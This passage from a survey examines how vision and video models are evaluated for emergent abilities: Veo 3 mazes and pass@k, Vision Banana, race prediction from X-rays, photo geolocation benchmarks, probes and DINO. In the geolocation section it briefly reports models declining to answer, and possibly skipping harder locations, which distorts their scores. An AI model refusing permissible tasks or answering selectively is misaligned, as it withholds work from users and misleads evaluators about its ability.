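| 5 × 5 | 14 | 78 | 74 | 92 | 16 |
| 7 × 7 | 2 | 38 | 40 | 72 | 8 |
| 9 × 9 | 2 | 12 | 22 | 8 | 0 |
| Irregular | 0 | 75 | 0 | not tested | not tested |

Veo 3 improved greatly on Veo 2, but its success rate fell steeply as the mazes grew. The irregular mazes were the most favourable to Veo 3, though all 40 were flips and rotations of ten hand-drawn designs. The two columns for Gemini, Google's language model, illustrate the difference between having information and being able to use it. Gemini solved 92% of the 5 × 5 mazes when they were given as typed characters, but only 16% when the same mazes were given as pictures.

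### Repeated attempts and well-chosen frames

Most of these scores use pass@10. To see how much that helps, suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. All *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

For *p* = 0.2 and *k* = 10 this is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, the 89% given earlier. The formula assumes every task is equally hard. A system that always solved one fifth of the tasks and never solved the rest would also succeed on 20% of its attempts, but its pass@10 would stay at 20%.

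The 93% for object extraction could therefore reflect very different success rates per attempt. The rate would be 23% if every picture were equally hard, but 93% if Veo 3 always succeeded on some pictures and always failed on the others. Ten random guesses of a number from one to nine would include the right number 69% of the time. Veo 3 is clearly above that level, while Veo 2, at 63%, is slightly below it.

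Choosing among frames raises scores in the same way. Each Veo video has 192 frames (eight seconds at 24 frames per second), and best-frame scoring uses the frame closest to the correct answer. With ten attempts, it chooses from 1,920 frames. Last-frame scoring fixes the frame in advance, but it can miss a correct answer because Veo tends to keep animating a scene after the task is complete. The table gives Veo 3's scores with ten attempts. In the symmetry task, the model had to complete a mirror image on a grid, with every cell the right colour.

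| Task | Best frame | Last frame |
|---|---|---|
| Edge detection | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Segmentation, green background | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| Symmetry, familiar shapes | 88% | 44% |
| Symmetry, random patterns | 100% | 72% |

Both methods test whether a correct answer turns up at all, but a user also has to recognise it. That is easy for a maze, where a program can check the path. For segmentation, the researchers selected the best frame by comparing it with the human annotation, and a user who had the annotation would not need the model. As a partial remedy, Wiedemer and colleagues suggest asking the model to show a signal, such as a glowing red dot, when the task is done.

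One task, visual analogies, was scored by majority vote. The model sees an object change and has to apply the same change to another object. On a single attempt, Veo 3 was right 95% of the time for changes of colour and 67% for changes of size, but only 29% for reflections and 19% for rotations, where chance is 33%. Voting over more attempts lowered the scores for reflections and rotations, because Veo 3 usually did reflect or rotate the object but along the wrong axis, so a wrong answer tended to win the vote. Pass@10 would have hidden this error, because extra attempts can never lower it.

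### Does one success show an ability?

Guessing alone can produce a success rate above zero, which Wiedemer and colleagues treat as a sign of an ability. Someone who guessed the number of animals twelve times, with a one-in-nine chance of being right each time, would be right at least once with probability 1 − (8/9)¹², or about 76%, and so would usually meet this standard for being able to count. In one buoyancy task, a hand drops a bottle cap into water, and the cap behaved correctly in seven of twelve videos. If floating and sinking are the only plausible outcomes, choosing between them at random would succeed about as often.

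The rule works much better when a model is very unlikely to succeed by chance. In the symmetry task, the empty half of the grid has 80 cells, so a single perfect completion of a random pattern is strong evidence that the model has used the other half. It doesn't show that the model can do so reliably. On several tasks, Veo 3 succeeded only once in twelve attempts, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2% to 38% for its true success rate.

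The researchers also argue that their scores are a lower bound on what the model can do, since a better prompt might raise them. They have good evidence that wording matters. Across ten phrasings of the symmetry task, Veo 3's first-attempt success rate ranged from 8% to 48% on familiar shapes and from 4% to 68% on random patterns. A plain request to reflect the pattern did fairly well, while a request for a time-lapse of a professional pixel artist did badly. But most of the published scores already benefit from carefully chosen prompts, ten attempts and often the best frame, so anyone who writes one prompt and takes the last frame should expect worse results.

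### The prompt rewriter and the undisclosed training data

Wiedemer and colleagues treat Veo and the language model that rewrites its prompts as a single system, and concede that the language model probably supplied the answer to some tasks, such as a small Sudoku. To test how much a language model could do by itself, they gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the pictures from three important tasks: driving a robot to a blue area, solving mazes and completing symmetrical patterns. Gemini could not reliably solve any of them.

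This is a reasonable check, but it covers only three kinds of task and tests the language model without the generator. Running the generator without the rewriter would have been more direct, but they report no such run. Nuefunnel's *Video Generation Models are zero-shot learners* informally compared Veo 3 with two other generators, Wan and Sora 2. It found all three good at perception but Veo 3 ahead on reasoning, and left open whether the rewriter was responsible for that lead.

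The doubt applies mainly to the puzzles. A few sentences of text can state the missing numbers in a Sudoku, but they can hardly specify an outline to within a few pixels, so the doubt does little to weaken the results for edges and segmentation.

Outsiders cannot tell how much practice Veo 3's training data provided on these tasks, because the researchers describe the data only as web-scale. The web contains green-screen footage, maze animations and demonstrations of segmentation software. The researchers suspect that green screens explain why Veo 3 segments better on a green background. If so, at least part of the skill comes from a common video format. They generated the test mazes and symmetry patterns themselves, so the model could not have recalled those particular pictures, but it may have trained on many hours of similar ones. Segmentation can still count as an emergent capacity, because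 nobody named it in the training objective.

*A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* (2026) reviews the field and finds plenty of tests, but no large training sets with matching protocols for holding out parts of the data. Researchers would need both to connect a model's reasoning to the data it learned from.

### Independent tests of video models

Guo and colleagues tested Veo 3 in twelve categories, including geometry, counting and medical images, generating six videos for each case. Five experts with doctoral-level training picked the cases from existing benchmarks and wrote prompts that avoided hinting at the answer. Veo 3 usually found a large, distinct object. It sometimes missed a motorcycle that was small or surrounded by clutter, and it never found a tiny, indistinct target, even when the prompt explained where to look. It could trace a short path with few branches, but in longer mazes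 it took wrong turns and jumped. Guo and colleagues conclude that such models are "not yet reliable" as zero-shot reasoners. They analyse only a handful of cases in each category, so the study is better evidence of the ways Veo 3 fails than of its failure rate.

In other tests, some videos ended with a correct frame but contained errors earlier. *Beyond the Last Frame* (2025) reports that Veo 3.1 scored 66% and Sora 2 scored 70% when only the last frame counted, but both scored below 30% when the whole video had to be correct. Wiedemer and colleagues avoided this problem in their maze scores by checking every frame. How the masks appeared hardly matters for segmentation, but a video meant to show step-by-step reasoning needs correct steps.

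In later benchmarks, models mostly perceive better than they reason. *RISE-Video* (2026) tests whether generated videos respect unstated rules of the world. Veo 3.1 had an accuracy of 22.3% and Sora 2 had 21.3%, the second and third best results. The models did notably better on colour, size and number than on other kinds of knowledge. When asked to show a person drinking from a bottle, only Veo 3.1 and Hailuo 2.3 had the person unscrew the cap first. *ViGoR-Bench* (2026) tested image and video models without further training and found that only the strongest, such as Nano Banana Pro and Sora 2 Pro, could produce accurate results on physical and symbolic problems. These benchmarks use their own tasks and scoring, so their low percentages don't directly contradict the Veo 3 study, but they make it hard to accept that a model which sometimes solves a maze has a general ability to plan.

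### Vision Banana: emergent or taught?

Depth estimation was among Veo 3's clearest failures. When prompted to colour a scene by distance, it could do little more than separate foreground from background. Either the network did not represent depth any more finely, or it could not translate its representation into the colour scale in the prompt.

Gabeur, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners*, addressed the second possibility by training a generator to answer in a fixed format. They continued training Nano Banana Pro, a successor to Nano Banana, on a mixture of its original data and examples of vision tasks, and called the result Vision Banana. A prompt might ask it to paint every skateboard pure yellow, and a program then collects the pixels close to that yellow.

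Depth required a code that turns any distance into a colour and back. With the settings they used, a distance of *d* metres becomes

f = 1 − (1 + d/10)⁻²,

which runs from 0 at the camera towards 1 at infinity. The value *f* marks a position on a path through the possible colours, from black to white. An object 1 metre away has *f* = 0.17, and one 10 metres away has *f* = 0.75. Half of the path covers roughly the first 4 metres, where accuracy matters most to a robot that has to grasp things. A program reverses the formula to recover distances from the generated picture.

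The table compares Vision Banana with specialised systems. Higher scores are better throughout. The depth score is the share of pixels whose estimated distance is within a factor of 1.25 of the true distance, averaged over four datasets.

| Task and benchmark | Vision Banana | Best listed rival not trained on the benchmark's data | A system trained on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying every pixel (Cityscapes) | 69.9 | 65.2 (SAM 3) | 84.2 (SegMan-L) |
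| Marking a described object (RefCOCOg) | 73.8 | 73.4 (SAM 3 with Gemini) | 83.8 (X-SAM) |
| Marking each object of a kind (SA-Co/Gold) | 47.5 | 24.6 (OWLv2) | 54.1 (SAM 3) |
| Distance in metres | 0.929 | 0.918 (Depth Anything 3) | none listed |

One model thus matches or narrowly beats several specialists that were not trained on the benchmark's own data. Its results are less even than the averages suggest. On nuScenes, a set of driving scenes not included in the table's depth average, it scored 0.643, while the specialist UniK3D scored 0.840.

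On SA-Co/Gold, most of Vision Banana's large lead over a rival, DINO-X, came from another model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The object is absent in most of the benchmark's questions, and Vision Banana was not trained to return an empty picture, so Gabeur and colleagues had Gemini decide first whether the object was there. The overall score depends on that decision as well as on the masks. On mask quality alone, Vision Banana scored 56.0 and DINO-X scored 55.2. Gabeur and colleagues acknowledge that earlier systems would probably have gained from the same help.

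Gabeur and colleagues call these results "zero-shot transfer", meaning that the model never trained on the benchmarks' own training data. But it did train on additional examples of the same types of task, namely three kinds of segmentation, depth, and the direction in which surfaces face. Google's in-house models supplied the answers for ordinary photographs, and rendering software produced the examples for the 3D tasks. Gabeur and colleagues describe the amount as small and mixed in at "a very low ratio". They don't give the ratio or the number of examples or training steps, and a small share of a very large training mixture could still be many pictures.

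Vision Banana's scored capacities were therefore taught, since its additional training covered all of them. The encoding that made them easy to teach may still have emerged earlier, when Nano Banana Pro learned to generate images. Gabeur and colleagues believe that it did and that tuning merely "unlocked" it. The depth results partly support this view. All the depth examples used in training were synthetic, yet the model judged distances well in real photographs, so its knowledge of what real rooms and streets look like probably came from the original training. The tuned model also generated and edited images about as well as the original, winning 53.5% of comparisons on generation and 47.8% on editing. It could also follow some requests it had not practised in that form, such as marking only the crescent-shaped croissants and giving each its own colour.

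Separating the abilities the model already had from those it gained in tuning requires the original model's scores on the same benchmarks. Gabeur and colleagues do not report these scores because, they explain, untuned generators don't keep to the required format closely enough for a program to decode their answers. That is a serious obstacle for distances in metres, but less so for segmentation. Wiedemer and colleagues were able to score the untuned Nano Banana on segmentation by letting it use any colours and recovering the masks from those. A second control would apply the same tuning to a network that had never been trained to generate images. If that network did nearly as well, the tuning examples would explain the result.

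## Systems that read information in images that people miss

With Vision Banana, it was hard to separate what the model had already learned from what its extra training taught it. Studies of medical images avoid that difficulty because researchers explicitly train a network to predict a known label from patients' records, such as the patient's sex. They test the network on new patients, preferably at other hospitals, and then remove parts of the image until accuracy falls.

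Nobody tells the network which visual feature to use to predict the label, and sometimes nobody knew that the image contained a useful one. Predicting the label is not itself an emergent capacity, because the network is trained to do it.

### How AUC measures detection

Most of these studies report AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms at every threshold. It equals the probability that the network scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one.

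Suppose a network scores five eyes for how likely each is to belong to a man. The three men's eyes score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the two women's eyes score 0.6 and 0.2. Of the six pairs of a man's eye and a woman's eye, the man's eye scores higher in five, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

AUC measures only the ranking. Yes-or-no answers also require a threshold. With a threshold of 0.65, the network classifies two of the men and neither of the women as male. If a different camera added 0.1 to every score, the AUC would stay at 0.83, but one woman's score would rise to 0.7 and the network would classify her as male. Two groups of patients can therefore have the same AUC and very different rates of false alarms.

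### Sex from photographs of the retina

Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017; journal version 2018), in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, trained neural networks on photographs of the back of the eye from 284,335 patients. They tested the networks on 12,026 other patients from UK Biobank, a large British health study, and 999 from EyePACS, an American service that screens for diabetic eye disease. The networks predicted patients' sex with an AUC of 0.97 in both groups.

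The other predictions varied in accuracy. The network's age estimates were off by 3.3 years on average in the UK Biobank group, compared with 7.1 years for always guessing the average age. For body-mass index the error was 3.29, hardly better than the 3.62 from guessing the average.

The UK Biobank test patients were mostly white and not diabetic, and one model of camera took all their photographs. The EyePACS test patients were mostly Hispanic and diabetic, and their clinics used several kinds of camera. A cue that works equally well in both groups is unlikely to be a quirk of one camera. However, both sources also supplied training images, so the test covered new patients but not new sources.

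Poplin and colleagues base the claim that people miss this information on what doctors had believed. They describe the risk factors they predicted, including sex, as "not previously thought to be present or quantifiable in retinal images". The ophthalmologists in the study looked at heat maps of the regions that most influenced each prediction, without knowing what the prediction was, and were not asked to predict the risk factors themselves. For sex, the maps mostly highlighted the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. The maps came from smaller networks than the ones with the best scores, and they show a location but not which property of the disc differs between men and women.

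### Recorded race from X-rays

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) removed parts of the image much more systematically. They trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, which they treat as a social category, not a biological one. Their three largest datasets were chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR (53,073 patients), CheXpert (65,400) and Emory University (90,518).

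Networks trained and tested on the same dataset predicted race with AUCs of 0.97 to 0.99 for Asian, Black and White patients. When tested on a different dataset, they had AUCs of 0.91 to 0.98. Networks could also predict race from mammograms, with an AUC of 0.81, and from chest CT scans, with AUCs of 0.87 and 0.90 on outside datasets.

Radiologists had generally assumed that this was almost impossible. A later study, *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, asked three radiologists, each with more than ten years' experience in chest imaging, to judge patients' race, sex and age from 480 chest X-rays. It compared them with a simple predictor that used the internal encoding of a foundation model (a large network trained on broad data for others to adapt). The study describes the predictor's performance as "beyond human levels". The predictor had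 been trained on labelled examples, while the radiologists had no practice. The comparison shows that experts do not pick up this skill in ordinary work, but they might still be able to learn it.

Gichoya and colleagues then degraded the MIMIC-CXR images in various ways.

| Images the network received | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| 160 × 160 pixels or larger | above 0.95 |
| Brightest areas clipped, to suppress bone | 0.96 (Black patients) |
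| Random noise added | 0.74 to 0.80 |
| Blurred | 0.64 to 0.72 |
| Most influential regions covered | 0.67 or higher |

Even at 4 × 4 pixels, the networks did better than chance. The researchers also used a high-pass filter, which keeps fine texture and discards broad shapes. Networks still predicted race well from filtered images that the radiologists on the team could not recognise as X-rays. In another test, the researchers divided each image into nine squares. Leaving out any one square made little difference, and in most cases a single square worked almost as well as the whole image.

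These tests failed to locate the cue, possibly because each of the nine squares carries its own copy, so removing one doesn't lower accuracy. What the tests show also depends on whether researchers retrain the network on the altered images. If a retrained network still succeeds, the remaining pixels contain usable information about race, but the original network may have relied on something else. If researchers test the original network, its accuracy may fall because they removed its cue, or only because the altered images are unlike its training data. Gichoya and colleagues retrained their networks for the tests with filters and single squares, so those results show how widely the information is spread through an X-ray.

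### Anatomy, machine settings or patient mix

The networks may be detecting differences in body shape, bone or disease. Gichoya and colleagues tested this by trying to predict race from such facts alone, without the images. The AUC was 0.55 for body-mass index and at most 0.61 for the patient's recorded diseases. Age, sex, disease and body build together reached only 0.65, far below the image-based networks. Body shape and bone could still contribute, because body-mass index is a crude summary of anatomy and clipping the bright areas may not have removed all the bone. There is also some support for the role of disease, since a network trained on data with the same mix of diseases in each racial group had an AUC of only 0.75. However, balancing data often means discarding some of it, which might account for part of the drop.

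The cue could also come from how the X-ray was made, since its appearance depends on the strength of the beam, the position of the patient, and the software that turns the detector's readings into shades of grey. Gichoya and colleagues doubted that these factors mattered much, because their networks worked across hospitals and when all the training images came from one hospital or one type of equipment. They also assumed that the hospitals that supplied the MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert datasets imaged patients in the same way regardless of race.

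That presumption is open to question, and success at a second hospital does not confirm it. Suppose both hospitals used portable bedside machines more often for one racial group than for another. A network that had learned to recognise bedside X-rays at the first would then appear to recognise race at the second.

Lotter (2024) investigated these acquisition settings. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) reports that he found technical factors such as the view (the direction of the beam through the chest) to be major contributors to race prediction. It also describes a 2023 study by Burns and colleagues, who predicted race using only a count of how many pixels had each shade of grey. The count leaves out where the pixels are, so it does not show the ribs, heart or lungs. It is affected by exposure, image processing and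 the size of the patient's body, so it cannot separate the effects of the machine from those of the anatomy.

*RadDiff* (2026) presents a method for describing in words how two sets of X-rays differ. The researchers trained a network on 15,000 chest X-rays, split equally among White, Asian and Black patients, and compared images of White and Asian patients. They conclude that non-biological factors largely drive race prediction. This agrees with Lotter, but a list of differences doesn't show which ones a network uses. The strongest evidence would come from hospitals that imaged every patient with the same settings and processing. If the AUC stayed near 0.97 there, differences in settings and processing could not be the main explanation.

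The evidence so far shows that X-rays contain usable information about recorded race that radiologists had not noticed. Much of it probably concerns how staff took the picture. A network that detects a machine setting has learned something real about the equipment rather than the patient's body.

### Whether disease models learn race unasked

Gichoya and colleagues trained their main networks on race labels. They also reported that they could predict race from the internal features of networks trained only to detect disease. If disease training had produced those features, recognising race would be an emergent capacity.

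Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, added the missing comparison. Using the same patients, they froze each network and trained a new final layer to predict race, a kind of probe that the next section examines. One network had trained only on everyday photographs from ImageNet, and another was untrained, with random weights. These are the AUCs on CheXpert.

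| Frozen network | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on disease, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Trained on disease, White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Trained on everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Random weights | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

Race could be predicted as accurately from the network trained on everyday photographs as from the networks trained to detect disease. Many ways of transforming an X-ray preserve some information about race, so predicting race from a disease network isn't evidence that the network learned to represent race through its disease training.

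*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* extends the finding to more kinds of image, reporting that disease models for X-rays, eye photographs and skin images contain information about race, sex and age. Glocker's comparison suggests caution about where that information came from, but training can still make a difference. *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, another 2023 study led by Glocker, found larger differences between racial groups in the internal features of a chest X-ray foundation model than in those of an ordinary disease model.

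Later studies tested whether disease predictions depend on this information. *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined this with 230,697 X-rays from 60,518 patients. Across six models, a linear predictor could tell Black from White patients with an average AUC of 0.83. When the researchers removed the part of the encoding that predicts race linearly and retrained the disease predictor, its AUC fell by only 0.0015. Removing the heart failure signal in the same way lowered it by 0.018, although heart failure was harder to predict, with an AUC of 0.77. However, a nonlinear network could still recover race after the removal, with an AUC of 0.91. The disease predictor therefore relied little on the linear signal, but it may have used race information in other forms.

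Sutariya and Petersen tried to make race harder to recover. They trained networks to diagnose disease from frontal X-rays, using one image per patient. A new final layer added to these networks predicted race with an AUC of only 0.64 on MIMIC-CXR and 0.62 on CheXpert. Cropping each image to a box around the lungs lowered the AUC for race on CheXpert to 0.59 and left diagnosis almost unchanged. Blacking out everything except the lungs and a margin around them lowered it to 0.57, but also lowered the AUC for diagnosis from 0.74 to 0.70. On MIMIC-CXR, neither method made much difference.

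Unequal error rates are weak evidence that a model uses race. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) tested 299 disease models and found no significant racial difference in AUC in any of them. With one threshold for all patients, though, false-alarm rates differed significantly in 259 models on MIMIC-CXR and in 140 on CheXpert, the same pattern as in the example of the camera that raised every score. A similar gap appeared in all 13 models built on a network with random weights, so a model can produce such a gap without having learned to represent race. Differences in patient mix explain part of the gap. When Glocker and colleagues matched the racial groups in the CheXpert test set by age and disease rate, the differences in false alarms disappeared for "no finding", but some remained for fluid around the lungs.

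### Locating photographs

Some general-purpose vision-language models (which take images and text and answer in text) can use the buildings, road markings, plants and writing in a photograph to estimate where it was taken. People already do this well, for example in the game GeoGuessr, where players see a Google Street View scene and mark its location on a map. This differs from predicting race from an X-ray, which people do not do well.

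Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GeoGuesser Bench*, tested 23 models on 282 Street View tasks. In 122 of them, a model could turn, zoom and move between panoramas for up to 40 steps before giving the coordinates of its starting point. An answer that is *d* kilometres off scores

S = 5000 exp(−10*d*/14,917).

An error of 100 km scores about 4,676 points, and an error of 1,000 km scores about 2,558. Forty-two of the starting points came from the 2023 and 2024 finals of the game's world championship. On these, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, averaged 4,352 points, equivalent to an error of 207 km. The better of the two finalists in each round averaged 4,770 points, equivalent to an error of 70 km.

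The comparison was uneven. The players had one minute and a map, while the models had more time but no map. Taking the better of two players also raises the human score. When Mao and colleagues stopped the models from moving, so that they could only turn and zoom, Claude Opus 4.8 rose to 4,646 points because it no longer wasted steps. The remaining gap of 124 points is about as large as the standard error of its original score, so 42 rounds are too few to tell whether the model is really behind. But choosing the best of several test conditions afterwards makes a model look better than it is, much as choosing the best frame did for Veo. On this evidence, the strongest of these models are close to expert players, but not above them.

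A model can also find where a photograph was taken without recognising anything in the scene if the file contains the coordinates as metadata. Mao and colleagues prevented this by giving the models newly rendered views without street labels or address boxes. The models also worked offline, so they could not search the web.

Memorization is harder to rule out, because the championship rounds were broadcast publicly and the models might have trained on them. To check, Mao and colleagues tested the models on 80 other locations, excluding any whose first view showed a famous landmark. Nineteen of the 23 models scored higher on these than on the championship rounds, and the models ranked in almost the same order on both sets, so exposure to the broadcasts probably did not inflate the scores. The models could still have trained on other pictures of the same streets, or used cues from the camera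 or the car that carried it, similar to the cues from an X-ray machine's settings.

In a separate trial with web search, 7 of 13 models improved on the championship rounds, but only 4 improved on the other locations. Kimi K2.5 nearly doubled its championship score, mainly because it stopped declining to answer. Gemini 3.5 Flash used up its steps searching and scored zero in every championship round. *Where on Earth?* (2025), which tested 13 models on 810 images, also found that web search did not reliably help when a picture held few clues. Its models scored up to 42.7% higher in some regions than in others, so a model with a good world average can still perform poorly in a particular place.

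Mao and colleagues also tested the models with only the top or bottom half of each view. Claude Opus 4.8 kept 98% of its score and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 33%. Either half evidently contained enough clues for the strongest model. The weaker results are harder to interpret, because the models often tilted the camera towards the missing half and more of them ran out of steps.

Missing answers can distort a score in either direction. GPT-5.2 averaged 1,243 points on the 80 chosen locations when each missing answer counted as zero, but 4,324 on the locations it answered. Its actual ability is probably between the two, since it may have declined the harder locations. *Unlocking Zero-Shot Geospatial Reasoning via Indirect Rewards* (2025) describes the opposite problem on IMAGEO-Bench, a test whose two main sets contain 6,152 images from around the world and 2,928 from the United States. Llama-3.2-90B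 seemed exceptionally good at predicting coordinates, but it had responded to only about 46% of the requests.

Models that could recognise a place could not always find things in it. Mao and colleagues set another 80 tasks about objects that were out of sight at the start, such as the name on a shop around the corner, and no model got more than 35% right. GPT-5.4 had the third-best score on the 80 chosen locations but tied for eighteenth at finding objects, where it answered after an average of 10.7 of the 40 steps.

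## Probes and interventions inside trained networks

A probe is a small predictor that researchers train to read a property from a network's internal activity. One example is the final layer that Glocker and colleagues trained to predict race from frozen disease-detection networks. Researchers can train a probe for any property they can label, even one that never appears in the network's answers. But a probe learns during its own training, and even an accurate one may read information that the network never uses.

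### What an accurate probe shows

For each input, a layer of a network produces a list of numbers, often thousands long. Researchers run labelled inputs through the frozen network, record the lists, and fit a predictor that turns a list into a label. They measure the predictor's accuracy on new inputs. High accuracy means that the layer contains information about the label that this type of predictor can use.

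The type of probe affects what its success shows about the network. A linear probe cannot compute XOR from the raw bits *a* and *b*, so if it can read XOR from a hidden layer, the network must have done the nonlinear part of the computation. A probe with its own hidden layer could compute XOR from the raw bits, so its success would not show whether the network had computed XOR or only passed the bits along.

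Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much of the work a probe does itself. They studied ELMo, a language model that represents each word of a sentence as a list of numbers, and trained probes to read the word's part of speech, choosing from 45 tags. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary one of the same 45 tags at random. "Dog" might get the tag for a past-tense verb, and would keep it wherever it appeared. ELMo could not have learned these tags, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They then defined

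selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are nearly tied on accuracy. But the probe with 1,000 hidden units could memorise almost any assignment of tags to words, so its 97.3% is weak evidence that ELMo organises words by part of speech. Two layers of the same model can also rank differently on selectivity than on accuracy. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that a word's identity may be easier to read from the first layer, which would help a probe memorise.

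Random tags are an imperfect control. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real English but has only one tag in the control task, so the control tests memorisation and not the use of context. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. By this measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

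Researchers still use control tasks, adapting the random labels to the shortcut they want to rule out. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether copying an internal state from a model's step-by-step working would rescue a failed answer. States from early in the working succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting how early a state came. As a control, the researchers shuffled the labels among states from the same position. Probes trained on the real labels still outperformed those trained on shuffled labels in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 in AUC for one model and 0.263 for the other.

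### Causal interventions

Even a selective probe can read information that the network does not use. Suppose an XOR network has a spare hidden unit that copies *a* but whose outgoing weight is zero. A probe would read *a* from the unit perfectly, yet deleting the unit would change none of the network's outputs. Similarly, in the chest X-ray study by Kim, Kim and colleagues, removing the linear signal for race from an encoding barely affected the prediction of disease.

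In a causal intervention, researchers change a network's internal activity and check whether its behaviour changes as predicted. Ablation removes part of the activity, such as by setting it to zero. Substitution, often called patching, replaces part of it with activity recorded from another input, another network or another stage of training. For example, researchers can patch attention patterns from later in training into earlier checkpoints.

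Ablation is a cruder method than substitution. Deleting activity can put a network in a state unlike any that occurred in training, so its performance may fall regardless of what the activity represented. A fair test therefore compares this drop with the drop caused by deleting an equally large random part. Substitution allows a more specific prediction. If some activity represents "42 characters so far", replacing it with the activity for 30 should make the network behave as if the line were shorter. A failed intervention is harder to interpret than a successful one, because the network may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere.

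### Units that respond to number

Sometimes researchers need no probe, because single units already respond to the property of interest. In *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network*, Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019) trained a network only to recognise objects in photographs. When they showed it displays of dots, they found units tuned to number, each responding most strongly to one number of dots and more weakly to others.

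They also checked whether the units kept responding to the same number when other features of the display changed. More dots usually cover more of the picture, so a unit that measured the dark area could otherwise be mistaken for one that registered number. According to a summary by the website Geometry Matters, almost 10% of the units specialised in a particular number.

Monkeys and other animals have number neurons without any training in number, and *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network*, a follow-up study, describes the artificial units as having the characteristic coding properties of these neurons. In the follow-up's ablation test, removing the units that responded most to an empty display impaired the network's judgements of zero, so at least those units contributed to the judgement. The resemblance to animals is weaker evidence that the network sees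 number as they do, because two systems can respond alike to dot displays and differently to other images. Model metamers, for example, are artificial images that a network encodes like a natural photograph but that people often cannot recognise.

Jang, Kim and colleagues at KAIST, a South Korean university, then tested whether number-tuned units need training to appear. In *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks* (2020), they randomly shuffled the weights within each convolutional layer (a layer that applies the same small filters across the whole picture) of AlexNet, an image-recognition network. They then showed the network patterns of 1 to 30 dots in three sets of displays and still found number-tuned units. The group's full paper, *Visual number sense in untrained deep neural networks* (2021), also reports that the responses of these units can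 support an abstract sense of number.

*Emergence of Emotion Selectivity in Deep Neural Networks* explains that both groups traced the tuning to sums of simpler responses. Suppose one unit's activity rises as the number of dots increases to five and then levels off, while another's stays high up to five dots and then falls. A unit that adds the two will respond most to five. A network with many random connections will contain many such combinations by chance.

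This rules out the most natural reading of the 2019 result, that learning to recognise objects created the number units. They still count as emergent, but training did not have to produce them. The shuffled network kept the overall mix of AlexNet's trained weight values, but shuffling destroyed their arrangement and anything specific the filters had learned about objects.

Training may still matter for images other than dot displays. *Visual number sense for real-world scenes* compared trained and untrained versions of AlexNet on pictures of real scenes and found that how groups of units represented number depended on training. A likely reason, which the study also suggests, is that dots are already separated from their background, whereas a network has to pick out the objects in a photograph before their number can affect its response.

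### Object outlines in self-supervised vision models

DINO, a method Caron and colleagues introduced in 2021, trains a vision network without labels. Two copies of the network, called student and teacher, receive different crops of the same photograph, and training adjusts the student until its output matches the teacher's. The network is a transformer, which cuts the picture into patches and updates its description of each patch by drawing on the others, in proportions called attention weights. An additional summary element gathers information from all the patches.

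When researchers displayed the attention weights of that summary element as a picture, the bright areas often followed the outline of the main object, even though DINO was trained without object labels. Training it to match two crops presumably favours whatever the crops have in common, which is often the object. An attention map shows where the summary gets its information, but not whether the network would behave differently without the outline.

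The patch descriptions also proved useful for marking objects. *Exploiting DINOv3-Based Self-Supervised Features for Robust Few-Shot Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) notes that, for tasks that need an answer at every point of the picture, they contained richer information than descriptions from networks trained with labels. This is evidence that the information is usable, but a further predictor still has to learn to turn the descriptions into masks.

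*DINOv3* (Siméoni and colleagues, 2025) presents the latest major version, which has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 1.689 billion images from public Instagram posts. The network's descriptions of individual patches got worse over long training runs, a problem that became serious at this scale. "Gram anchoring" corrects this by recording how similar an earlier, better state of the network finds every pair of patches in an image, and penalising the student for departing from that pattern. *GramLoop* (2026) points out that the description of each patch can still change as long as the relations between patches stay the same.

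The outlines therefore emerged in DINO without being part of its objective, whereas DINOv3's objective was designed to preserve the relations between patches that make outlines easy to recover. The pattern it preserves still came from the network's own earlier training, not from human labels. *DINOv3* reports that the model outperformed specialised systems on a broad range of tasks without further tuning. The model was still in wide use a year later. GramLoop builds on a frozen DINOv3, and *UltraBench 2* (2026), a benchmark for ultrasound images, includes it as a strong general-purpose baseline.

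### Maps in the memory of blind agents

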